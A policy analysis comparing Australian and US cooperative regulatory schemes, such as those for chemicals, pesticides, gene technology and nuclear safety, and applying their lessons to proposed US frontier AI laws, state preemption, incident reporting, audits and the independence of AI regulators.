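The problem is different for industrial chemicals, such as those in paints, plastics and cleaning products. A national scheme has assessed them since 1990, but the states have had most of the power to control their effects on the environment. In 2021 Australia's national parliament passed an Act creating a register in which the minister lists chemicals and the controls each one needs. The Act requires the minister to consult the state environment ministers first.

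Listing a chemical does not by itself create obligations in a state. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Making sense of industrial chemical regulation* explains that state regulators can enforce the register only after their state passes a law adopting it. All the environment ministers agreed to adopt it, but their agreement set no binding deadline for the parliaments.

The consultancy EnviX checked on progress in November 2025, more than four years after the national Act. Queensland and New South Wales had made the register's controls binding, and the Australian Capital Territory had passed rules that would start in May 2026. Victoria's law did not mention the register, but Victorian officials considered the law's general duties on pollution sufficient. Western Australia had consulted on draft regulations two years earlier and had no date for enacting them. South Australia was still working on a policy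 and hoped to finish by the end of 2026. EnviX found no official information for the Northern Territory.

Tasmania's case is the most instructive because it shows that a state can delay a national scheme without deciding to. Nobody there seems to have opposed the register. EPA Tasmania's *Industrial Chemicals Environmental Management Standard (IChEMS)* confirms that the state signed the national agreement and was drafting a law. According to EnviX, the government had given other bills priority.

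This weakens the case for one arrangement considered in the discussion of radiation, in which a national body would test AI models and the states would enforce the easier rules. The national body could be ready within a year while several states still had no power to act on its test results. One remedy is for the national law to apply directly in any state that has not yet adopted it, as the American coal mining Act does.

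### Why national officers could not simply enforce state law

States could also avoid the delay by letting national officers enforce state law. Australian governments tried this in the 1990s, most ambitiously in company law. Each state applied the same Corporations Law, national prosecutors brought the criminal cases, and the Federal Court heard many of the civil ones. Two High Court decisions then undermined the arrangement.

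The first dealt with courts. Since 1988 governments had let federal and state courts hear each other's civil cases, so that parties would not waste time arguing over which court to use. In *Re Wakim; Ex parte McNally* (1999), the High Court of Australia struck down the part that let federal courts hear state cases. The vote was six to one, according to the Queensland Parliamentary Library's *Jurisdictional Cross-Vesting in the Light of Re Wakim* (1999). Chapter III of the constitution lists the kinds of case that federal courts may hear, and the states could not add to that list, even with the national parliament's consent. As a result, most company law cases had to leave the Federal Court.

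The second decision, the High Court of Australia's *The Queen v Hughes* (2000), concerned national prosecutors enforcing state law. Craig Hughes and a finance broker allegedly raised $300,000 from investors in Western Australia, who were told they could double their money in 90 days. The money went to a securities firm in the United States. The national Director of Public Prosecutions charged both men with offences under Western Australia's version of the Corporations Law, and Hughes argued that the Director had no authority to do so.

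He lost, but the reasoning worried governments. The court held that a state cannot give work to a national officer unless a national law also authorises it. If the national law makes the work a duty, that law must rest on one of the national parliament's own powers. The judges found such a duty here, partly because Western Australia had barred its own officers from doing the work, so there might be nobody to act if the national prosecutor could also decline. The prosecution survived because the money went overseas, which brought the case within the national powers over foreign trade and external affairs. The judges thought that most company offences would also fall within national powers, but they did not decide whether a purely local scheme run by individuals would.

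Graeme Hill pointed out in *R v Hughes and the Future of Co-Operative Legislative Schemes* (2000) that national prosecutors would now have to spend time checking each case for a link to national power. The day after the ruling, the responsible minister called for urgent legislation to restore certainty (Australian Treasury, *High Courts Decision in the Queen v Hughes*, 2000). Governments settled on a referral of powers for company law in 2001.

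Graeme Hill also suggested that drafters check whether a state law gives the officer the job and a national law permits it. They should then ask whether the officer has a duty to do the job. Courts are likely to infer a duty if nobody else may do the job. Drafters should also ask whether the job is coercive, as a prosecution is, because a coercive job may need the support of a national power even if the officer has no duty to do it.

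Suppose that in the invented federation, West's AI law gave the national prosecutor sole authority to prosecute a partnership that failed to report an incident. If no national power covered the partnership, it could argue that the case was invalid, and West's own prosecutors could not take over. West should therefore let its own officers prosecute as well. A court would then be less likely to infer that the national prosecutor had a duty to act, and West's officers could bring the case if the national prosecutor could not.

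### Repairing the pesticide scheme

The pesticide scheme also relied on national officers working under state law. After *Hughes*, the doubts extended to the national registration authority, the prosecutor, the appeals tribunal, and the inspectors and analysts, according to the NSW Parliament's *Agricultural and Veterinary Chemicals (New South Wales) Amendment Bill 2001* (2001). While checking, officials also found that the state Acts had never expressly given inspectors and analysts any powers, because the drafters had assumed those powers were implied.

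State and national governments both acted to repair the scheme in 2001. The states gave the powers again, this time naming the inspectors and analysts, and validated what the officers had already done. The Parliament of Australia's *Agricultural and Veterinary Chemicals Legislation Amendment Act 2001* expressly allowed national officers and the tribunal to accept these jobs. Where a state law gives a national officer a duty that the constitution does not let a state impose, the Act treats the duty as coming from national law if the national parliament could impose it, and as never given if it could not.

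This stops one invalid duty from putting the rest of the scheme at risk. It cannot extend national power, so a purely local case might still need a state officer. It also did not return any of the state cases that *Re Wakim* had removed from the Federal Court.

The repair was retrospective, and governments usually avoid retrospective laws because they can take away people's rights. In the Queensland Parliament's *Agricultural and Veterinary Chemicals (Queensland) Amendment Bill 2001* (2001), officials acknowledged this but argued that the scheme had run for more than seven years on the assumption that it was valid. The new laws did not affect cases that the courts had finally decided. Retrospective repair can work for a pesticide authority, since nobody seems to have overturned its registrations in the meantime. An AI regulator would be in a worse position if a developer raised the same objection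 during an emergency.

### One theft under two sets of rules

American law creates less difficulty when state officers enforce federal law than when federal officers enforce state law, because Congress can invite state officers to do so as long as they are free to refuse. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill on frontier AI that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, includes such an offer. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

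A hypothetical theft shows how the bill differs from the state laws. On 1 February 2027, a large developer in California discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. On 21 February, a gang in Ohio uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer does business in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws are all in force, but Ohio has no such law. The second column of the table assumes that Congress has passed the bill and that its duties have begun.

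| | The three state laws | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The theft leads to a death or injury | The theft itself |
| Deadline | 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 15 days in California | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new AI office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and any state attorney general who has opted in |
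| Who inspects | No routine inspector; in Illinois, a private auditor from 2028 | A private auditor every year; for the largest developers, a licensed verification organisation as well |
| Who sues the developer | The attorney general of each of the three states | The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who has opted in |
| Who collects the penalty | Each state that wins its case | The federal government if it sues; the penalty clause lets a state sue to collect, but does not settle whether it keeps the money |

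Under the state laws, the developer could go nearly three weeks without reporting the theft of its weights, because such a theft counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt. Even after the patient's death, the developer would have to report only once it learned that its model was involved, and the hospital might not know which model the gang had used. Three states would then receive reports about an attack in Ohio, but none of their laws requires them to tell Ohio.

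Ohio could prosecute the gang, but its attorney general could not sue the developer under another state's AI law. California, New York and Illinois could each fine the developer for the same late report, because their laws share no rule against double punishment like the one in Australia's gene technology scheme. California and New York could also sue if the developer had ignored the security measures in its own published framework. The duty to follow those measures does not start in Illinois until 2028.

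Under the federal bill, the first report would be due by 4 February, 17 days before the attack. The reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes this deadline, which an earlier federal proposal set at 15 days. The post also notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. Members of the public could file reports too, so the hospital could tell the Under Secretary what it had seen without waiting for the developer.

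If Ohio's attorney general had opted in, the report would reach Ohio before the gang struck. But the reports are confidential, and the Under Secretary must restrict them to people with a specific need to know, so the attorney general might be unable to warn hospitals what to look for.

Attorneys general must opt in under regulations, but the bill allows the Under Secretary to write them without requiring it or setting a deadline. An Under Secretary who did not want the states involved could delay the regulations for years. Congress could fix this by requiring them within 180 days, the deadline the bill sets for several other rules.

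An attorney general who had opted in could sue for up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost the developer $10 million. The state would first have to send the federal government a copy of its complaint, unless there was no time. The bill does not require the theft or the harm to have happened in the state that sues. It also covers smaller frontier developers, which the state laws do not fine for failing to report.

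Federal lawyers would still have priority. If the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same violation while that case continued. If Ohio sued first and the federal government followed, a court would pause the overlapping claims in Ohio's case. Those claims could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. This keeps a developer from facing the federal government and several states over one late report. But a federal administration that was friendly to the developer could file its own case and settle for a small penalty, which might end Ohio's case. If the federal government did nothing, several states could sue over the same report, and the penalty clause has no rule for choosing between them.

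Private organisations would still do most of the inspection. The auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its own framework, which must cover the security of its weights. Attorneys general who had opted in would receive a redacted copy of the audit. The largest developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate and report at least every six months.

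The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. This would do little about a theft, because the order would bind the developer and the gang would still have its copy.

State attorneys general might matter most if the new federal office is weak. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, predicts that the office would be unprepared and underpowered. Attorneys general could sue without waiting for the office, but only over duties in the federal law. Those duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If thieves took a dangerous model trained with less computing, the developer would have no federal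 duty to report the theft. States might not be able to fill that gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new incident-reporting duties on frontier developers.

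## Deciding what states may add

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could enforce the federal duty to report incidents, but the state legislature could not add a reporting duty of its own. Anyone drafting matching laws has to decide whether states may add to the national text, because some will want to go further.

Drafters have four main options. A floor sets a national minimum that states may exceed. A ceiling stops states from exceeding the national rule. A freeze blocks state rules for a limited time. Reserving subjects gives the national parliament control of one matter, such as safety, and leaves others, such as land use, to the states.

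Suppose a national law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting AI incidents. Under a floor, West could cut the limit to 24 hours for its own developers. Under a ceiling it could not, and under a freeze it would have to wait until the freeze ended. If the law reserved land use to the states, West could refuse permission for a data centre but could not change the deadline.

In the United States, Congress can spell out which state laws an Act preempts. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law conflicts with the federal one, or that federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state law.

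### A pause with an end date

The main US law on industrial chemicals combines a freeze with a ceiling. Congress rewrote it in 2016, after states had spent years restricting chemicals that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had left alone. Once the EPA publishes the scope of its risk review for a high-priority chemical, states can't introduce new restrictions on it. The freeze lasts until the EPA finishes the review or misses its three-year deadline, which can be extended by six months.

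If the EPA then finds no unreasonable risk, or issues its own restrictions, its decision displaces state restrictions on the same uses and risks. States can still copy the federal restriction, and they can require companies to report information that the EPA doesn't ask for. Congress also exempted state restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016 and action under certain older state laws, such as California's 1986 law on chemical warnings.

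A state can ask for a waiver from the pause. The EPA must grant it if the state's rule would not unduly burden interstate trade or breach federal law, and if peer-reviewed science supports the state's concern. If the EPA doesn't decide within 110 days, the state gets the waiver automatically.

These time limits matter because the EPA has missed many of its review deadlines. Without the limits, a slow agency could have blocked the states for years while protecting no one. An AI version would need much shorter limits, because a three-year pause would outlast several generations of models.

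### Nuclear plants and canola

The courts largely created the division between radiation safety and other subjects. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their high-level waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court agreed with the utilities that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, apart from the powers it had handed to states. But the court upheld the law because it accepted California's economic reason for it. The state had argued that without a disposal site, waste might force plants to shut down and leave customers with the bill.

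Virginia went further and banned uranium mining. A company that owned a large deposit argued that legislators had really been worried about radiation from milling the ore and storing the waste, both of which the federal government regulates. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court let the ban stand, six to three, because federal law did not regulate mining on private land. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, refused to judge a statute by legislators' hidden motives.

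These cases would help a state that restricted data centres because of electricity prices. They would do little for a state audit of AI developers, since the Illinois law is openly about catastrophic risk and a court would not have to infer its motive.

Australia's gene technology scheme has a similar division. The national regulator decides whether a genetically modified crop is safe. In 2003 the gene technology ministers issued a policy principle that recognises areas a state has set aside to keep modified and unmodified crops separate for marketing purposes. The regulator licensed modified canola for commercial growing the same year, and the main canola-growing states soon stopped farmers from planting it.

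Most of those bans have since ended. New South Wales and Victoria allowed modified canola in 2008 and Western Australia in 2010. South Australia lifted its ban on the mainland in 2020 but kept it on Kangaroo Island, where growers sell unmodified canola to Japan at a premium. Tasmania has extended its ban to 2029. In a 2019 review for South Australia's government, the economist Kym Anderson found little sign of a premium for mainland growers and estimated that the ban had cost them at least $33 million since 2004.

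The zones let states disagree without reopening the regulator's safety assessment. However, a government that distrusted the regulator could give marketing as its reason, and this would be hard to disprove. The cost of a zone fell mostly on the state's own farmers, which limited the harm to the rest of the country, whereas a state restriction on training AI models could affect users everywhere.

### The AI bills

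The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws would have frozen them without setting federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. Two Republican senators then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the exceptions were meaningless because the new text still blocked any state law that placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

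*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language that November. When that attempt also failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December whose stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones" (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). An executive order can't repeal state laws, so this one pressured states in other ways. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a draft federal law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

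In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration considered inherently interstate, and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their zoning powers and their general laws on matters such as fraud.

Two House members, Obernolte and Trahan, put the idea into a discussion draft in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development means what a company does before release, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws, their common-law remedies, and their power to regulate the use of AI and anything else that happens on or after release.

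Unlike the 2025 freeze, the June draft would have replaced the state duties with federal ones. In a question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. It separately listed the laws that the draft would simply preempt, including one that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

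The freeze drew opposition from both parties. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress on 16 June to remove it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

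The sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, section 9 stops states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary mentions no three-year limit on this clause, so it works as a ceiling. States keep their general laws, laws protecting children, rules for people and companies that use AI, and rules on what the state buys and uses.

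That satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June clause and now supports the bill, according to a later release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Public Knowledge also signed a September letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that asked Senate leaders for "a strong floor" that states could exceed. The bill does not set such a floor in the three areas it covers.

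Senate negotiators were working on a different bargain. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By the end of September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

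After the election, House members moved towards a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Revisions to the FRONTIER Act from the same day would reportedly keep stronger state rules too.

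The SAFE AI Act had no bill text when its sponsors published its outline, and they were still asking for comments. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### What courts can do without Congress

Companies can challenge a state AI law even if Congress has not legislated on AI. The Supreme Court reads the Commerce Clause as implicitly limiting how states can affect interstate trade, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down laws that favour local firms over outsiders. They can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but challengers rarely win on that ground.

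The closest recent precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. California gets nearly all its pork from other states, and the producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The Court rejected that argument.

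Illinois applies its audit to developers wherever they are based, so a claim that it discriminates against out-of-state developers would be weak. A developer would do better to argue that the burden is excessive, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue would struggle to show this for one audit a year. The argument would be stronger if many states demanded separate audits of the same model, or if one state's rules made it impossible to comply with another's.

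The first big court fight over a state AI law did not settle these questions. In 2024 Colorado passed an Act that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The executive order criticised it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and the Justice Department joined on its side. The state held off enforcement, and in May, before any ruling on the merits, its legislature replaced the Act with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The lawsuit may have influenced the legislature, which suggests that a federal task force can affect state law without winning a case.

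Congress can also remove this threat by clearly authorising states to regulate an area, because the dormant Commerce Clause then no longer restricts them. This is how states came to regulate insurance with little interference from the courts. A federal AI law that sets minimum standards should therefore expressly authorise stronger state rules. If it only rules out preemption, a developer could still argue that those rules burden interstate trade.

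### The Illinois audit under each clause

The table shows how each approach would affect the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028, which checks whether a large developer is complying with its own safety framework.

| Clause | Type | Would the Illinois audit survive? |
|---|---|---|
| House provision, 2025 | Ten-year freeze | No |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Yes, unless a court struck it down |
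| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Ceiling on AI development | Probably not, if Congress enacted them |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on development rules | Mostly not, until the freeze ended |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling on three subjects | No |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Floor | Yes, going by its sponsors' description |
| 2016 chemicals law, adapted to AI | Pause with exceptions | Probably, as an existing duty |

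The June draft is the hardest to interpret. Much of a safety framework concerns testing before release, so auditing that work looks like regulating development, while checking how a company reports incidents in a released model does not. Illinois could also argue that an audit of a company's compliance is not a rule about how to develop a model. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, interprets the clause as limited to laws that target model development. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, warns that the clause could preempt all three state frontier laws, and the sponsors expected it to cover them.

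The draft also has two definitions of deployment. For most purposes, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. The preemption section requires only that the company make it "available for use", with no mention of a third party. A company that used a new model internally for months might have deployed it under the second definition but not the first. Illinois could then claim the right to audit that period, while the company argued that the model was still in development.

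If the draft became law on 1 July 2027, the freeze would start at once, before the first Illinois audit. Large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to hire a federally licensed verification organisation, so they might face no audit requirement under either law in the first half of 2028. Unless Congress renewed them, the federal audit duty and the freeze would both expire on 1 July 2030, and Illinois could probably enforce its law again.

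While it lasted, the federal audit would be more demanding in some ways. It would take place twice a year and judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to decide. But Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report. Section 112 of the June draft sends the reports to a federal official, exempts them from freedom of information requests, and doesn't require their publication.

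The same section would have protected auditors from almost all lawsuits if a model they had checked caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only in federal court, only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The preemption clause has an exception for common-law remedies, but the exception applies only to that clause's own section, so a hospital that lost $50 million because of a negligent audit would have no claim against the auditor under any state's law.

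The FRONTIER Act restores publication of a redacted audit report and makes the audit annual. It also changes which companies need one. Illinois bases the requirement on revenue, while the bill applies it to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. The bill would therefore cover some well-funded start-ups that Illinois doesn't, such as a developer with $100 million in revenue that had spent $1.5 billion on AI. It would also exempt some established companies that Illinois covers, such as a developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent $800 million.

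Illinois might argue that its audit survives because section 9 concerns "new" obligations, and the state enacted this one before the bill could become law. That argument would be difficult to win, because the sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law as one of the clause's targets. Illinois might do better by relying on section 9's exception for state purchasing rules. The state could perhaps buy AI services only from developers that agreed to its audit, though this would bind only companies that wanted the state's business. The Supreme Court has also ruled that a state can't use its purchasing power to punish conduct that federal law already regulates, so the wording of the purchasing exception would matter.

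Section 9 of the bill would appear to block two of the proposals that California's governor released in November, independent testing and wider incident reporting, because they fall within its three subjects. Those subjects do not include a state power to order an emergency shutdown or a limit on using AI to design its own successors. California might therefore be able to order a shutdown but not require the developer to report the incident that would justify it. The developer would argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal emergency power. The June draft would probably have blocked the limit on AI-designed models, because that limit regulates development directly.

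### One rule or several

The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines and so call for a national rule. Their co-sponsor Scott Peters prefers clear, uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' view that consistent standards encourage innovation. Without a federal ceiling on state rules, the strictest large state can in practice set the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in it.

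The concern about a patchwork of state laws is fair, but the three state frontier laws are similar enough that a developer can meet all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. State rules on the use of AI vary much more. The June and July clauses would make the frontier laws uniform but leave most of the rules on use unchanged.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has relied on the states' work. The FRONTIER Act's frameworks, incident reports and annual audits all have counterparts in state law, and CSIS draws on state experience in its advice on a federal framework. State legislators also told Congress that a freeze would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly. If the 2025 freeze had passed, it would have stopped all three state laws before anyone could learn from them.

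Comparing a state that has a rule with one that does not would probably reveal little about the rule's effect on frontier developers, although the method works in most fields. A frontier developer is likely to use the same safety framework everywhere, so an Illinois audit would probably change its behaviour in Ohio too. States can still show whether a duty is workable, what it costs and what the reports contain. Once several states have done that for the same duty, further small variations mainly add paperwork. The case for letting states try new duties is therefore stronger than the case for letting them keep different deadlines for old ones.

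The most practical dispute is over federal capacity. Trahan's office said that the federal government could implement the standards better than the states. That may become true, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption would take effect immediately, while a market of qualified outside assessors would take years to develop. ARI also notes that the bill gives whistleblowers no protected way to report violations. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock calls the June draft the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make it harmful on balance.

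Congress may be able to pass a federal law only if that law preempts state ones. Companies have less reason to accept new federal duties if the state duties remain, and WLF argues that any preemption will take a bipartisan compromise. The SAFE AI Act gives some reason to doubt that a ceiling is necessary, because a Republican has sponsored it. But nobody knows whether a floor could pass both chambers.

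The federal law might also fail in court after it has displaced the state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this "a bold bet" by the sponsors. Congress could reduce the risk by making each part of the ceiling depend on the federal duty that replaces it. The Illinois audit would continue until federally licensed assessors were ready, and would resume if a court struck down the federal audit or Congress let it expire. Developers would lose some certainty, but the companies that Illinois covers would still be audited whenever the federal audit was unavailable. Companies that only the federal bill covers would have no audit during those periods.

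## Keeping the regulator independent

If a federal audit replaced the Illinois one, its value would depend on the federal office that licenses the auditors. A government can weaken such an office by choosing a compliant head, sacking an uncooperative one, ordering a particular decision or cutting the budget. The office can also lose the experts it needs to question companies' claims, or its staff can grow too close to the companies to want to question them. Regulators are often well protected against only some of these threats, and the three that oversee gene technology, pesticides and nuclear materials have different weaknesses.

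### A regulator whom nine governments appoint

Australia's Gene Technology Regulator has the strongest legal protection of the three. Under the version of the Act published in March 2016, the Governor-General appoints the regulator for three to five years on the national government's advice, but only if a majority of the nine governments agree. The national government is one of the nine, so its candidate needs support from at least four states or territories. Removing a regulator for misbehaviour or incapacity requires the same majority. Removal on a few other grounds, such as bankruptcy or failing to declare a financial interest, needs no vote.

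Nobody can tell the regulator whether to grant a particular licence or what conditions to attach. Ministers can set general policy, but the Act limits their binding policy principles to ethical questions, marketing zones for crops and any other subjects listed in the regulations. They can also issue guidelines on anything relevant to the regulator's work, which the regulator must consider but need not follow. The regulator can report to the national parliament at any time, which makes it hard for a minister to suppress a warning.

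To keep the regulator independent of industry, the Act bars the appointment of anyone who has a financial interest in a company whose main business is gene technology, or who worked for one in the previous two years. The section doesn't restrict where the regulator can work after leaving office. An AI law with the same rule for companies whose main business is AI would exclude someone who had just left Anthropic, but perhaps not someone who had just left Google, whose main business is advertising. A broader rule would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

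The protection is weaker for staff and money. The head of a government department supplies the regulator's staff. The Act lets the office charge fees and keeps the money in a separate account, but in practice applicants pay nothing and the national budget covers the cost. When the post is vacant, the national minister can also appoint an acting regulator without asking the states, so a government that couldn't win their support for its candidate could still fill the office temporarily.

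Answering to nine governments protects the regulator's individual decisions but slows changes to the rules. The regulator can decide a licence application without waiting for a ministers' meeting, but the new tiers of control that reviewers proposed in 2018 had to wait for one, and officials were still drafting the regulations eight years later. Part of the reason may be that gene technology is a small part of each minister's job. In the Australian Department of Health's 2018 list of ministers, for example, Tasmania's minister was also responsible for racing and the Northern Territory's for a regional sports event.

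### Moving the pesticide authority

The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority also administers an applied law on behalf of the states, but the states had no vote on its location. In November 2016 the national government ordered it to move from Canberra to Armidale, a country town in the electorate of the agriculture minister, Barnaby Joyce. The government's consultants had estimated that the move would cost more than $20 million and bring little economic benefit. Many of the authority's scientists left rather than move, and its approvals fell behind schedule. Nobody had interfered with its decisions about chemicals, but it had lost much of the expertise it needed to make them.

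In 2023, after a Senate committee heard allegations of staff misconduct, the law firm Clayton Utz reviewed the authority. The firm found serious problems with governance and a reluctance to use the stronger enforcement powers. Some of the authority's reviews of older chemicals had been running for almost twenty years. The firm also raised concerns that the authority had grown too close to the industry it regulated. The agriculture minister, Murray Watt, blamed much of the trouble on the relocation, though he had a political interest in doing so because a rival party had ordered it.

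The authority's chair and chief executive resigned. The government asked Ken Matthews, who had led the 2021 review of pesticide regulation, to examine the authority's structure and governance, and Watt directed the authority to finish its overdue chemical reviews. His direction is a good example of why a regulator should not be free from all instructions. The gene technology Act takes a better approach, barring ministers from deciding individual licences but letting them set general policy.

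The authority's funding may also have contributed. Companies pay most of its costs through application fees and levies on sales. They press the authority to decide on applications for new products, but have good reason not to press it to finish reviews of their old ones. An AI regulator funded by fees for approving new models could neglect the models already in use for the same reason.

### The president's power over the nuclear regulator

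Congress designed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to resist political pressure. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In 2025 President Trump tested nearly all of this. In February he ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he told the commission to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, which it later proposed to drop. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to law.

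A year later the Supreme Court made that objection very hard to sustain. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* says the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The NRC licenses reactors, inspects them and fines their operators, so its commissioners are almost certainly included.

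The court left some room for exceptions. On the same day, it decided a separate case about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) describes the result as a win for the bank's independence. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, and gave federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples. A body that only tested AI models and published the results would have a better claim to protection than one that could fine a developer or stop a release. Its protection would still be uncertain, since neither of his examples is much like a testing laboratory.

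Congress can still protect an agency by funding it for several years at a time, setting qualifications for its head and requiring it to publish its findings. If a president dismisses an official for publishing an unwelcome report, the official's successor has the same duty to publish.

The president can't dismiss the state officials who regulate radioactive materials in the 41 Agreement States. That protects how they enforce the standard, but the NRC writes the standard, and states have to copy its most important rules. A president who controls the NRC can therefore still change what those officials enforce.

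### The federal AI office

The federal government already has a small body that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the Commerce Department. Companies share their models with it voluntarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

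In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but extra money would do little for the public if the centre still published nothing.

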